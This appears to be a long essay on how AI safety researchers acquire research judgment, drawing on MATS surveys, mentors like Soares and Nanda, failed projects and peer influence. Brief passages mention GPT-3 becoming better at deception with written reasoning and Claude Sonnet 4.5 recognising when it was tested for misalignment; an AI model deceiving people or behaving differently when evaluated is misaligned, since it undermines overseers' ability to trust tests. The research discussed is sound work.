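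Kwa also said that Soares would start from two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it isn't, then explore concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared. Kwa became a lot more competent at exploring the cases, but he never learned to find the intuitions and didn't really know how Soares did it. He thought Gillen or Hebbar might be better at it, since they had met with Soares more. If he was right, the part of the method that was hardest to explain also took the most contact to learn, as we would expect if mentors teach judgment by example. But Gillen and Hebbar may have had more meetings because they already thought more like Soares.

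Timing may partly explain why Kwa and Gillen disagree. Kwa went part-time after March 2023. Barnett thought things changed around June, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began trying to learn specific research methods. Gillen had arrived a month earlier, so he missed most of the confusion and got the best of the mentoring.

Shortly before the dialogue, the team also spoke to Buck Shlegeris. Kwa had joined partly on a bet that everyone else trying to understand cognition was doing it wrong, and that this team might do it right. Shlegeris pointed out that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to expect many easy discoveries. Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard this and Shlegeris's other criticisms sooner.

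This is a good example of criticism changing a specific belief, since Kwa had hardly any time to absorb how Shlegeris thinks. But by then the team had spent most of a year without impressive results, and the same argument might have persuaded Kwa less in September 2022, when the bet still looked exciting.

### Mentors who added little or misled

Kwa also described a case in which asking for a mentor's verdict went badly. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked Soares which research outside the team's main direction he would approve of. They came up with two ideas. One was to get a system whose workings could be inspected to solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on them part-time for several months and made little progress. When he asked for advice, he found that Soares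 had never been very excited about either.

Soares remembered the exchange differently. In a reply that Bird Concept and colleagues added to the dialogue, he recalled saying that he didn't see how such a project would work, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn from it. He had been trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results, but Kwa had come for approval and thought he had got some.

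Weekly meetings could have revealed a difference like this within a week. Instead, Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Assuming a five-day week, that averages more than three hours a week, compared with two for the median scholar in MATS's winter programme. The team had plenty of its mentor's time, but if it went in a wrong direction just after he left, he might not correct it for five weeks. Barnett thought they had often lost several months to work that Soares didn't find promising. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, but Soares had said this would be more of a burden for him. Soares recalled being reluctant to give the project much personal attention, and said the team had settled for an intermittent arrangement.

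Criticism also depends on what the learner is willing to show. According to Kwa, Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, and the team learned to voice less disagreement. Rocket and colleagues found a milder form of this problem at MATS. Mentors there help decide which scholars continue, so scholars can be reluctant to reveal that something is going wrong, and the mistakes they most want to hide may be the ones that most need a mentor's attention.

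In Jay Bailey's case, the mentor clearly intervened, and the effect was discouraging. In *Reflections on My First Year of AI Safety Research*, Bailey describes joining MATS under Owain Evans, who had a list of projects he wanted done, but they weren't ready when the scholars arrived. While waiting, Bailey and another scholar tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model, became better at deception when it wrote out its reasoning first. It did, and they had a write-up within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help people make AI systems more capable.

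Bailey thought the danger was smaller than Evans did, but complied. Afterwards he showed less initiative and seems to have learned to wait for instructions, and he didn't get much done in the rest of the programme. He blamed himself for some of this. He had applied to many mentors because he wanted to get into MATS rather than do a particular kind of research, and he thought he should have coped better with one disappointment. Apollo Research later demonstrated an improved version of the idea at an international summit on AI safety, after which Bailey considered it safe to discuss. That doesn't settle whether Evans was right, because the idea may have been risky to discuss earlier.

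Other mentors were absent or unsuited to the scholar. One winter scholar had a remote mentor who met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last few weeks, mostly to hear updates, and gave almost no help with the project between meetings. Another had a mentor who was encouraging but knew only the outline of the project, so the scholar turned to a colleague and a research manager for guidance. A third had two mentors. One wanted to write code without discussing the larger purpose, and the other left the direction so open that the scholar was mostly on their own. Nanda warned Wiblin's listeners that famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy or because good researchers aren't necessarily patient teachers.

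These cases don't count much against the view that mentors change judgment, because the mentors were absent. A more serious difficulty is that some people had their mentors' full attention and regretted following their advice. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, in a comment reproduced by Olah, said that most of the errors in his research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and added that they could apply this to his own advice. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias. Plenty of people have presumably ignored a mentor's criticism and wasted a year, and few of them become prominent enough to be asked about their methods.

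### Predicting the mentor instead of the truth

As a learner gets better at Olah's exercise, the risk grows that she will adopt her mentor's mistakes. She finds out how well her scores match his, but neither of them finds out how the ideas would have turned out. Suppose idea 6, the one about sincere reasoning, would have worked. She learns to stop proposing ideas like it. Nobody tries them, so neither of them discovers that he was wrong, and her predictions of his scores keep improving.

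Nanda's argument that feedback is scarce is a reason to consult a mentor, but it also gives reason to doubt the mentor's own judgment. If a researcher gets three informative results a year, a mentor with ten years' experience has had about thirty. That is many more than the learner has had, but still few from which to learn which kinds of project succeed, especially in a field whose methods change every couple of years.

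A good reply is that learners should seek a mentor's reasons rather than his verdicts. *The obvious reason to form inside views is to form truer beliefs* illustrates this with two imaginary researchers. Alice, who is senior, thinks it important to make AI systems more robust, meaning more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Bob takes her word for it and starts a project on robustness. Because he doesn't know all the reasons for her view, he will probably improve a different kind of robustness from the one she had in mind, and so achieve nothing for alignment. The essay recommends using senior researchers to decide "what to think about, rather than what to believe". Bob should first work out how greater robustness would reduce the risk from AI, and he may end up disagreeing with Alice.

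Bob's project fails even if Alice is right. So a learner who copies verdicts does badly even with a good mentor, and has a practical reason to ask for the argument. In the ten-idea example, the mentor objected to idea 6 because the learner couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. She can check that claim, and if she later thinks of a way to tell, she has grounds to return to the idea whatever he thinks of it.

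Some of Soares's team learned his views without simply adopting them. Kwa said that an essay by Soares on how AI systems might suddenly become dangerous had once seemed vague and confusing but now felt perfectly natural. He still put the chance that it was basically true at less than 80%. Barnett, having acquired his Nate-hat, was stepping back to work out what he actually believed. Ariana Azarbal, another former scholar quoted by Turner and Cloud, said she had learned to form and test her own opinions about alignment, though her statement comes from the same recruiting page.

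The reply is weaker when a mentor can't give his reasons. If mentors teach by example, much of what a learner absorbs is never stated, and she can hardly examine a habit she hasn't noticed acquiring. Olah suggests that she can partly protect herself by watching for other people trying ideas she once had and comparing the results with what she expected. She can also look for nearby groups of researchers with different taste and try to state their view in its strongest form. If she also kept her mentor's old scores, she would slowly build a record of where he tends to go wrong. But she went to a mentor in the first place because this kind of feedback is slow, and a beginner may reasonably decide that, for a few years, an imperfect guide is better than her own guesses.

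### Telling criticism from example

None of these accounts fully separates criticism from example. A mentor who explains an objection aloud also shows how he reasons. Kwa's conversation with Shlegeris comes closest to criticism alone, but even there Kwa could have learned something from how Shlegeris approached the problem. Barnett could have built his Nate-hat from dozens of objections to his own proposals or from long days of listening to Soares think, and he may not know which.

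Nanda's preparatory course for the winter 2023-24 programme came closest to teaching by example alone. Rocket and colleagues report that he accepted 30 people, who could watch him do research live in the first three weeks. They also read papers, programmed in pairs and worked on research problems together, so their progress would not show the effect of his example alone. After a two-week research sprint, ten of them went on to work under him and receive his criticism. Comparing them with the other twenty would not isolate the effect of that criticism, because Nanda picked the ten mainly for how well they did in the sprint, and they would probably have gone on to make better choices even without it.

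A programme could cheaply run a cleaner test of criticism against example. It could randomly assign scholars either to receive a mentor's scores and objections on ten of their own ideas or to watch the same mentor think aloud about ten of someone else's. Both groups would then rate a new set of ideas that other researchers had already tried, without seeing the results. If the scholars who received criticism predicted the results as well as those who watched, mentors could help many more people by commenting on their ideas in writing. If they did clearly worse, mentors would do better to take on fewer scholars and let them watch.

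## The case that one's own projects change judgment, above all failures

A learner who practises predicting her mentor's opinions can become very good at it while both of them are wrong. If she runs the experiment he advised against, she may settle a question that they couldn't settle by talking. Every project involves a prediction, if only that the work deserves the next three months, and the result can prove either of them wrong, regardless of seniority or skill in argument. On this view she should learn most from failures, because people rarely start projects they expect to fail, so a failure contradicts something she believed. She has also lost three months to the mistake, which should make it hard to forget.

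Several alignment researchers have described their own failed or abandoned projects. The most useful accounts cover what the researcher expected to work, what happened and what they learned. The researcher's later choices show whether the lesson lasted.

### Testing ideas sooner

Rowan Wang published advice for other beginners at 17, after about five months of studying the inner workings of transformers. *Lessons After a Couple Months of Trying to Do ML Research* (Wang, 2022) recommends having many ideas, predicting what will happen and then checking. One exercise is to pick a component of a model, predict what a graph of its statistics will look like, and then plot it. Wang also suggests thinking of ideas before reading much about a field. If somebody has already published the answer, though, a quick search can replace an experiment.

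This is practice at predicting, and Wang doesn't describe a failed project or a later choice that the practice improved. Wang wants the feedback to come from mentors and reading as well as experiments, and calls finding a good mentor "very important".

Lawrence Chan gives similar advice in *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research* and names the projects that taught it to him. He tells new researchers to touch reality as soon as possible, which means running an experiment or attempting a proof that could show their beliefs to be wrong. In late 2016 and early 2017, he spent a month on neural networks with a tree-like structure, expecting them to suit language because language seemed tree-shaped. He spent most of that month fixing his code. He was wrong about the networks, and he thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had tried small models on toy tasks designed to favour trees. He stayed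 with the idea partly because he had no others in machine learning.

Chan then joined a project on teaching AI systems what people value by having the systems choose the most informative questions to ask. It relied on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty. Several well-known professors had recently reported good results with these networks, but after several months nothing had come of the project. A few months later, a research engineer in the same group found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan's team had used, often couldn't approximate simple four-dimensional distributions. Chan learned to try other people's tools on an easy problem before relying on them. Without the engineer's finding, he could just as well have concluded that asking informative questions was a bad idea, or that he was a bad programmer.

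It is less clear that these failures changed what Chan did. During the pandemic, at least three years after the tree-shaped networks, he abandoned a paper that a conference had rejected for lacking a study with human subjects. The study would have been simple, but he didn't want to run it. He says he was very gloomy at the time and has since become much better at tedious work.

Chan's advice can also mislead. Scott Emmons, another researcher, warned that improvements on toy problems often disappear on real ones, so a quick test may give the wrong answer. Chan added a note agreeing. He also says that much of the advice is aimed at his past self and that some readers may need the opposite. A researcher who already gives up after one bad result is probably one of them.

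### A record kept during the work

Chan wrote years after the events. Kwa's journal has an advantage because he wrote it within days of his mistakes and included some that a memoir would probably leave out. Good evidence that he learned from them would be a similar situation that he handled differently, and the journal contains something close to that.

In mid-November 2023 Kwa found that his Go-playing network was scoring well on his measure only because it kept playing in two corners. By 5 December he was testing a circuit-finding method on a small model whose correct circuit, with 11 connections, he already knew. The method returned a circuit with two connections and a nearly perfect score. This time Kwa distrusted the good score and spent much of a week looking for a bug in his code, but there wasn't one. He tested a circuit by replacing the activity outside it with activity from a different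 input. Some of the missing components gave the same output for every valid input, so replacing their activity changed nothing, and the test couldn't show that they belonged in the circuit.

The corner moves may have taught him to be suspicious of good scores. But he had been a little suspicious of the Go network too, before he looked at its moves. And in December the result contradicted a known answer, so almost anyone would have checked.

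He dealt with another failure much faster. He and his collaborators were studying what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, and one of them had hoped to avoid the resulting problems by assuming that the measure's errors were rarely extreme. On the evening of 14 November, Kwa and a colleague thought of a counterexample. It showed them exactly which assumption was too weak, which few failed experiments do. Two weeks later he had a sketch of a proof for a harder case, and in May 2024 he posted work on the same subject.

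The journal also helps to check a larger lesson Kwa drew from his year at MIRI. In September 2023 he said he was looking for projects with better feedback. Two months later he listed three problems with existing methods for finding circuits and decided to start with the one that offered the best feedback. He later moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and in March 2026 METR published his description of an exercise its researchers had carried out. These choices fit the lesson. But by Chan's account the whole field moved strongly towards experiments in 2023 and 2024, so Kwa might have ended up in similar work even if his year at MIRI had been successful.

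### A doctorate that went well

Alex Turner regrets spending so long on doctoral research that succeeded by ordinary academic standards. He worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for large side effects, and on theorems about when such systems would tend to seek power. One of his impact measures produced cautious behaviour in complicated simulated environments. He also proved what had been a mystery to him in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave two of his papers a spotlight. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) called the impact measure pointless for aligning advanced AI and wished he had stopped working on both subjects far earlier. He thought he had chosen comfortable problems because finishing theorems felt good.

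Turner did not learn this from a failed experiment. In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, advised him to draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem, but Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to keep reading papers. In spring 2022 Quintin Pope came to him with a theory of alignment based on how people acquire stable values. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, and decided to promote it although he expected to look a little silly. By the time he published the retrospective he was writing posts to explain the theory, so he had begun to act on the lesson. In a reply to a reader, he also credited some of that spring's improvement to a work of fiction.

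Some readers doubted that Turner had made mistakes. One, who had also given up impact measures, asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner answered that he found it hard to imagine anyone later saying that alignment might not have been solved without that work. The reader thought someone quite plausibly could say so, because the work could help people build systems that don't seek power, and added that it was already useful for persuading machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. Another reader thought Turner was describing a normal doctorate, in which students rightly defer to others at first and question them more as they learn. If these readers are right, Turner's judgment in 2019 was better than he came to believe, and he may have drawn the wrong lesson.

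### A team that changed its question

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind published its aims both before and after its disappointing results. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had been trying to improve numbers such as how well an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity, without knowing whether better numbers meant a more useful tool. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives grounds for that doubt, reporting that newer autoencoders reconstruct activity better but don't seem to be any better at detecting concepts in difficult conditions.

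Nanda says the work became more productive when the team started choosing practical tasks to find out what it could do with the method. This complicates the case for learning from failure, because the team's judgment had apparently improved before the autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe. With its old measures, the team might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

Smith and colleagues offered several possible explanations for the loss. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended, or the autoencoder might have missed the concept. They trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activity, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information. They also noted that using autoencoders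 to find and remove accidental patterns in their data may have helped the rival method.

Even so, the team relied on other groups' failures to interpret its own. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. Nanda was also influenced by a success at Anthropic. Researchers there had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested for misaligned behaviour, and largely got round the problem by subtracting the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts. Nanda was struck that something so simple had worked when more ambitious methods had not.

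Later practice fits the lesson better in this case than in any of the others. The team's members now explore a new direction for about two weeks, then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach or another project. This is Nanda's own description, and it doesn't show whether the team now chooses better projects, but the two-week limit is a specific change that colleagues could check.

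### Pivoting and publishing

A salaried team can drop a project after two weeks without much harm to anyone's career. Dropping one is harder for MATS scholars, who have about ten weeks and will often need a job afterwards. MATS staff said in 2023 that some mentors play down research outputs and encourage scholars to change direction often so that they develop better research taste. The staff expected the programme to do more good through scholars' later careers than through the research they did during it.

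Scholars still left worried about their publications. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, they named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment more often than anything else, and more of them named it than at the start. Rocket and colleagues found that over 60% named it at the end of the following winter programme. This may be because scholars learned during the programme how much publications matter to employers, rather than because they pivoted often.

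If two weeks is enough to test a direction, a scholar with ten weeks can run five tests, or run one and spend eight weeks writing a paper. Running five tests gives more practice at choosing and stopping projects, but the scholar may abandon good ones too early and never find out. Writing a paper gives the scholar something to show an employer. Chan came to think that most researchers need to produce something concrete, however small, to stay motivated.

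The winter programme gave scholars some reason to commit early. They submitted a research plan halfway through, and MATS could consider its grade when deciding who would continue into the extension from April to July, when it expected scholars to turn their projects into publications. A scholar who realised in the seventh week that her project was hopeless would have been right to drop it, but her graded plan would have been for that project.

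### What a failure tells a beginner

A project's outcome reveals less about whether the idea was good than advocates of learning from projects assume. Suppose half of all ideas are good and bad ideas always fail. Suppose also that a beginner gets a good idea to work only 30% of the time, because of bugs, badly chosen tests or lack of time, while an experienced researcher does so 90% of the time.

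| | Beginner | Experienced researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an idea was good, before the project | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it was good, after a failure | 41% | 9% |
| Average information from one project | 0.17 bits | 0.76 bits |

After a failure, the experienced researcher can be fairly sure that the idea was bad, but the beginner has learned hardly anything about it. On average, she gets less information from a whole project than the 0.28 bits she would get from one verdict by a mentor who is right 80% of the time. She would learn much more from a success, since only good ideas succeed in this example. She may still learn a lot from a failure about how she works, if she can find out what went wrong.

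Kwa's year at MIRI is consistent with this. His team dropped several research directions because they were intractable or irrelevant, and in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues he said they had learned very little from doing so. He thought people trying to gain a skill should choose problems on which they succeed at least half the time, whereas the beginner in the table succeeds only 15% of the time.

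His teammate Gillen learned more from smaller failures. Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, so Gillen worked through examples and revised the model. He then found that the agent had to model its own future planning, which helped him better understand why earlier researchers had worked on that problem. None of this was new to the field, and the model still had many faults, but each time he knew what had failed and could try to fix it.

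The four teammates also drew different conclusions from the year. Kwa wanted cleaner and more tractable problems. Gillen planned to keep working on confusing problems because few others do, and to practise on similar ones, partly to judge whether he should give up. Barnett wondered whether the technical work was too hard and whether he should turn to communication and politics instead. Hebbar was still fairly excited about his own direction and didn't share Kwa's complaint that the problems weren't concrete enough. Because their talents differ, more than one of them could have been right about what to do next, but Kwa and Hebbar can't both have been right about whether the year went badly for lack of concrete problems.

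Experienced researchers disagree in the same way about sparse autoencoders. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked with Kwa on the Go project, discusses one study in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. In that study, autoencoders combined with automatic explanations of their units seemed to work as well on random networks as on trained ones. He attributes this result mainly to the poor quality of automatic explanations, which he expects to improve.

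### Who found the fault

Researchers in these accounts diagnosed some failures without help. Kwa saw the corner moves when he displayed the games, and he worked out on his own why the two-connection circuit had passed. These faults were narrow, and he could check his explanation directly.

Other people usually helped with the larger questions. An engineer found the weakness in Chan's Bayesian networks. Shlegeris gave Kwa reasons to think the MIRI project had been a poor bet, although Kwa had noticed the shortage of concrete problems some months earlier. Pope's theory led Turner to reconsider his doctoral work, and the DeepMind team compared its results with those of other groups. In cases like these, it makes little sense to credit only the failure or only the colleague with changing the researcher's judgment. Kwa might not have asked what was wrong without a disappointing year, and he might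 not have understood it without Shlegeris.

Turner's case suggests that advice may not help until a researcher has more experience. Filan's recommendation had no effect in 2019, and three years later Turner thought it had been right. But Turner's projects hadn't failed in between, so he may have simply known more by then, or found Pope's theory more exciting than Filan's exercise. He later revised his explanation of why he had been slow to see the problem, and he may also remember events as simpler than they were.

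The accounts also come from people who stayed in research long enough to look back on it. Someone who spent a year on a failed project, concluded that she had no talent for alignment and took a job elsewhere is unlikely to publish an essay about her research judgment. If she drew the wrong lesson from bad luck, the published accounts make failure look more instructive than it is. But she may have been right to leave, and may have judged better when to stop than some who stayed.

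## The case that peers and surroundings change judgment

The engineer who found the weakness in Chan's Bayesian networks was a colleague in his research group, not his mentor, and Pope wasn't Turner's mentor either. Colleagues can do much of what a mentor does, and they are around far more. Half an hour of research talk with colleagues each working day would add up to 25 hours over ten weeks. The median MATS scholar in winter 2023-24 spent two hours a week with a mentor, or 20 hours over the same period.

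Peers also give feedback sooner than mentors do. A scholar who meets her mentor every Thursday and has a bad idea on Friday may spend four working days on it before her mentor hears about it. Someone at the next desk may have already tried the idea and can tell her the same day. The summer 2023 scholar who credited all-day research talk with colleagues told Rocket et al. that it had improved research iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3".

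She can also ask a colleague things she would be embarrassed to ask her mentor, whose endorsement helps decide whether she continues into the extension. Colleagues have no say in that decision, though they may want the same jobs. This may help explain why 82% of alumni rated peers as valuable, while 72% said the same of mentors. Tests of doctoral students' skills also offer some evidence that near-peers matter, because students tended to progress more when postdoctoral researchers were active in their laboratory.

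### Learning by osmosis

One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that the biggest benefit was a better picture of the alignment field, which came from seminars, peers, other people's mentors and conversations at parties. The alumnus called this "an osmosis process" and found it "hard to attribute to specific people".

Judgment could plausibly grow in the same way. Someone who has heard forty people explain what they are working on and why they dropped their last project will have a rough idea of which projects tend to stall, even if no single conversation was memorable. If so, researchers asked to name who changed their judgment would give peers too little credit, because one mentor is easier to name than forty acquaintances. But this claim is vague and hard to check. The alumnus described knowledge of the field, which MATS would call breadth, and didn't mention a project they would now choose differently.

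Another alumnus said the sense of community had helped them refine their ideas in ways they never could have outside Berkeley. A third had met researchers who later asked them for comments on drafts, and thought this contact had led to better-developed views on many research agendas. Commenting on drafts is practice at judging research, but after a year or two of it most people would feel that their views had developed, whether or not those views had become more accurate.

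### Two changes of mind

Turner gives a much more specific account of one change of mind. He had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and, like many researchers, expected a very capable AI system trained this way to end up pursuing reward, the signal that it has done well, for its own sake. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) he argued that this was a mistake. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would probably come to care about rubbish, and would have no particular reason to seize the button that delivers the reward. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that an AI system could safely maximise, and work out how training can build good ways of thinking into it.

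Turner wrote that many conversations with Pope, who challenged his unstated assumptions, made the insight possible. Pope was not senior to him. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice about a theory the two developed together, describes Turner as a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre in Berkeley. Pope was still a doctoral student when Filan interviewed him in 2023. Turner wasn't sure which of them had thought of the idea, and an alumnus would find it even harder to divide credit among everyone at a party.

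It is less clear that the change was an improvement. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target* cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Turner later limited his essay's claims to one family of algorithms and corrected a statement about how reward works within it. Pope had helped him question one assumption, but the two had not caught that error in their conversations.

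In *Retrospective: 12 (sic) Months Since MIRI*, a former MIRI contractor says that what helped them was mainly having people to talk to. MIRI traditionally held that its own research was very hard but that nobody else's had a chance of making AI safe. When the contract ended, the contractor set aside the rest of September to find out whether this was true, then continued for two more months. They became too embarrassed by their lack of progress to talk to people, and their work slowly stopped.

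In January the contractor went to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, and talked to other participants and to people at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers. While explaining an idea, the contractor sometimes found a better way to put it. By the end of the month the contractor had identified a question whose answer could decide between MIRI's kind of research and other kinds, and an experiment to help answer it. Mikita Balesni, an Apollo researcher based in the office, had spent a weekend helping to build a first version of the experiment.

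The contractor doesn't report that anyone at LISA supplied the answer. Explaining the ideas from the beginning to listeners who were new to them may have helped, and a mentor who already knew the ideas would not have needed that explanation. The contractor also credits the relief of no longer having to settle the question quickly, which they might have felt on an engineering course anywhere.

They later led a team of four on the same research, where they avoided questions that might have shown much of the work to be useless and continued far too long on broken assumptions. The month at LISA seems to have helped them find a good question but not to have made them much better at noticing when to stop. They managed a second team better a few months later, but by then they had practice, which may explain the improvement.

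### When the surroundings mislead

Bailey's account in *Reflections on My First Year of AI Safety Research* shows how peers can also lead someone astray. At MATS he was surrounded by very ambitious people and felt encouraged to try to solve the whole alignment problem. Though he was a software engineer, he spent a lot of his time there trying to improve his mathematics. He later called this counterproductive, because he would never catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads. Even if nobody gave him bad advice, he may have adopted a goal that suited the people around him better than it suited him.

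Learners who are ashamed of not knowing something may hide it from peers as well as from mentors. Bailey met Joseph Bloom in the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, and later joined his interpretability project. Bailey sometimes needed more information to do a task but was reluctant to ask, because he assumed he wouldn't need it if he were smarter.

The collaboration did teach Bailey to contribute where he was relatively strongest. He came to this conclusion after a slow start, when he began doing engineering tasks that Bloom wanted done but kept putting off. He then applied for jobs evaluating AI models, which used his engineering skills, and joined a British government task force on AI safety. Governments' and AI companies' new interest in such evaluations also influenced him, so his decision wasn't due to Bloom alone.

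### Research managers

MATS first tried out research managers in autumn 2023, with the scholars of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Research managers check in with scholars but don't supervise the technical work. Each week a staff member asked the scholars how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed and what feedback they had for Perez, then sent him a report. MATS extended the role that winter, and 92% of the 56 scholars who filled in the final survey had met a research manager at least once.

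Some scholars described help with research judgment. One told Rocket and colleagues that their manager had given them "a space to question what I was working on" and where it was going. Another's manager encouraged them to think about the larger purpose of their research direction. A third valued the perspective of someone who was not their mentor. A manager can ask why a scholar is doing a project without knowing whether the project is good, and a scholar who has to answer every week may start asking herself the same question.

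Most of the evidence suggests a smaller effect. The median scholar called research management a small portion of the programme's value and credited it with ten extra productive hours. One mentor thought they and their scholar would probably have chosen the same direction without the manager, but later. Forty percent of mentors with managers suggested that their manager could use more research experience. Managers may have helped scholars work faster more often than they improved their choice of research direction.

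Coaches have one advantage over mentors, which is that scholars can admit doubts to them more safely. Suppose a scholar suspects in the fifth week that her project is failing. She might lose her mentor's endorsement if she told him, so she may keep quiet and carry on. In summer 2023, MATS had coaches who did not share what scholars told them with mentors or other evaluators, so she could have told a coach without that risk. Talking about it would also have given her a chance to find out whether her suspicion was justified, which is a large part of learning when to stop.

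MATS gave up some of this protection when it replaced the coaches with research managers. Its staff had found that strict confidentiality kept mentors from learning things they could have acted on, so managers began to pass information to mentors. MATS had planned for this to happen with scholars' consent. One winter scholar still valued having someone they could "safely talk with" about dilemmas and confusions, but a mentor liked having a check on anything the scholar "doesn't say directly to me". A scholar who knew this might be more careful about what they told their manager.

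### Morale, contacts and information

Peers could be extremely valuable without changing a researcher's judgment. One alumnus found independent research gruelling and lonely, and doubted they would be as committed to AI safety without the people they met through MATS. Another joined the LISA office and got information from friends in different organisations. The median winter scholar gained five professionals to ask for advice and five potential collaborators during the programme.

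If one of those friends tells a scholar that another team has already run her experiment, she will drop it and probably do something more useful. Her research has improved, but she might choose just as badly in a field where she knows nobody. This matters a good deal if she later leads a team on a subject that none of her friends knows, though less if she keeps those friends for the rest of her career.

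Peers may also be too kind. One winter scholar asked the staff member responsible for the cohort's wellbeing whether to be more positive or more realistic when discussing other scholars' projects. Both can be useful, but scholars who will eat dinner together for the next two months have an obvious reason to be positive.

### Agreement that feels like insight

A close group can also make its members more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose a scholar has no idea whether a research direction is promising, and five colleagues all tell her it is. If each is right 60% of the time and they formed their opinions independently, she should be about 88% sure. If all five are repeating what one respected researcher said, she should be only 60% sure. She and her colleagues may not know which has happened.

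As with a mentor, a researcher can get better at predicting her group's opinions even when the group is wrong, and her colleagues will probably tell her that her taste has improved. She may then feel that it has and rate herself higher on a survey, much as she would if the group were right.

Transformer, a publication whose main funder also supports much AI safety research, argues in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that insularity endangers the whole field. The article describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, where groupthink may be mistaken for truth. Its main example is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers.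 Some academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods.

The complaint about reinvention is the stronger evidence of the two, because anyone can check whether a method already existed, and a colleague from outside the group might have pointed out that it did. Popularity alone is weak evidence that peers influenced one another. Some kind of interpretability featured in 52% of winter scholars' talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%, but MATS chose the mentors first and then chose scholars to suit them. Hendrycks blamed leaders and funders, who can make a topic popular even among people who never meet.

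The researchers who compared proposals for Baig, Joren and Benton agreed far less often than they should have if the field had given everyone the same taste. This is also some evidence against strong convergence, although people can share a sense of which topics are respectable and still disagree about two proposals on the same topic.

Even people who run shared offices have doubted the surrounding community. Lightcone closed its offices in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, explained that the offices' value had depended heavily on the surrounding community being roughly on track. An office that helps people exchange ideas quickly will also help bad ideas spread.

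### Separating peers from fashion

MATS has had two chances to measure the effect of peers by comparing remote scholars with those who attended in person. Ten of the 60 scholars in summer 2023 were remote, as were five of the 63 in the winter. Rocket and colleagues report that remote winter scholars gained fewer professional connections, but they don't say whether these scholars' self-rated judgment improved less. The numbers are very small, and people who stay at home may differ in other ways, but a large gap in improvement would still have suggested that peers matter.

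The winter programme's discussion groups offered a better opportunity to learn whether peers change judgment. Scholars met for seven weeks to discuss questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise AI safety research, and one scholar mentioned that the groups were random. If the groups were random and their members ended up with more similar views than scholars in different groups, peers would be the likely reason. To test this, MATS would have had to ask scholars for their views before and after the discussions. The median scholar attended only four of the seven discussions, so any effect might have been small.

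More similar views could still be better or worse. MATS could have asked the same scholars to predict the results of experiments that other researchers had finished but not yet published. The predictions should become more accurate if peers improve judgment, but only more alike if peers mainly spread fashions. Scholars would have to predict alone, on subjects their friends don't work on, so that well-connected scholars couldn't do well just by having heard the results.

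## Can researchers tell what changed their judgment?

Someone whose judgment improved through a year of office conversation may sincerely credit the one mentor who comes to mind. Reports like this can mislead for four reasons. People often misidentify the causes of their own thinking. They misremember how they used to think. The standard they judge themselves by can change over time. And people who would have reported something different may never have answered the survey or been admitted to the programme. These problems need different remedies. For example, notes kept at the time help with memory but don't correct for who was admitted.

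### Crediting the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment published in 1931 by the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another solution. Few discovered the hardest, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds.

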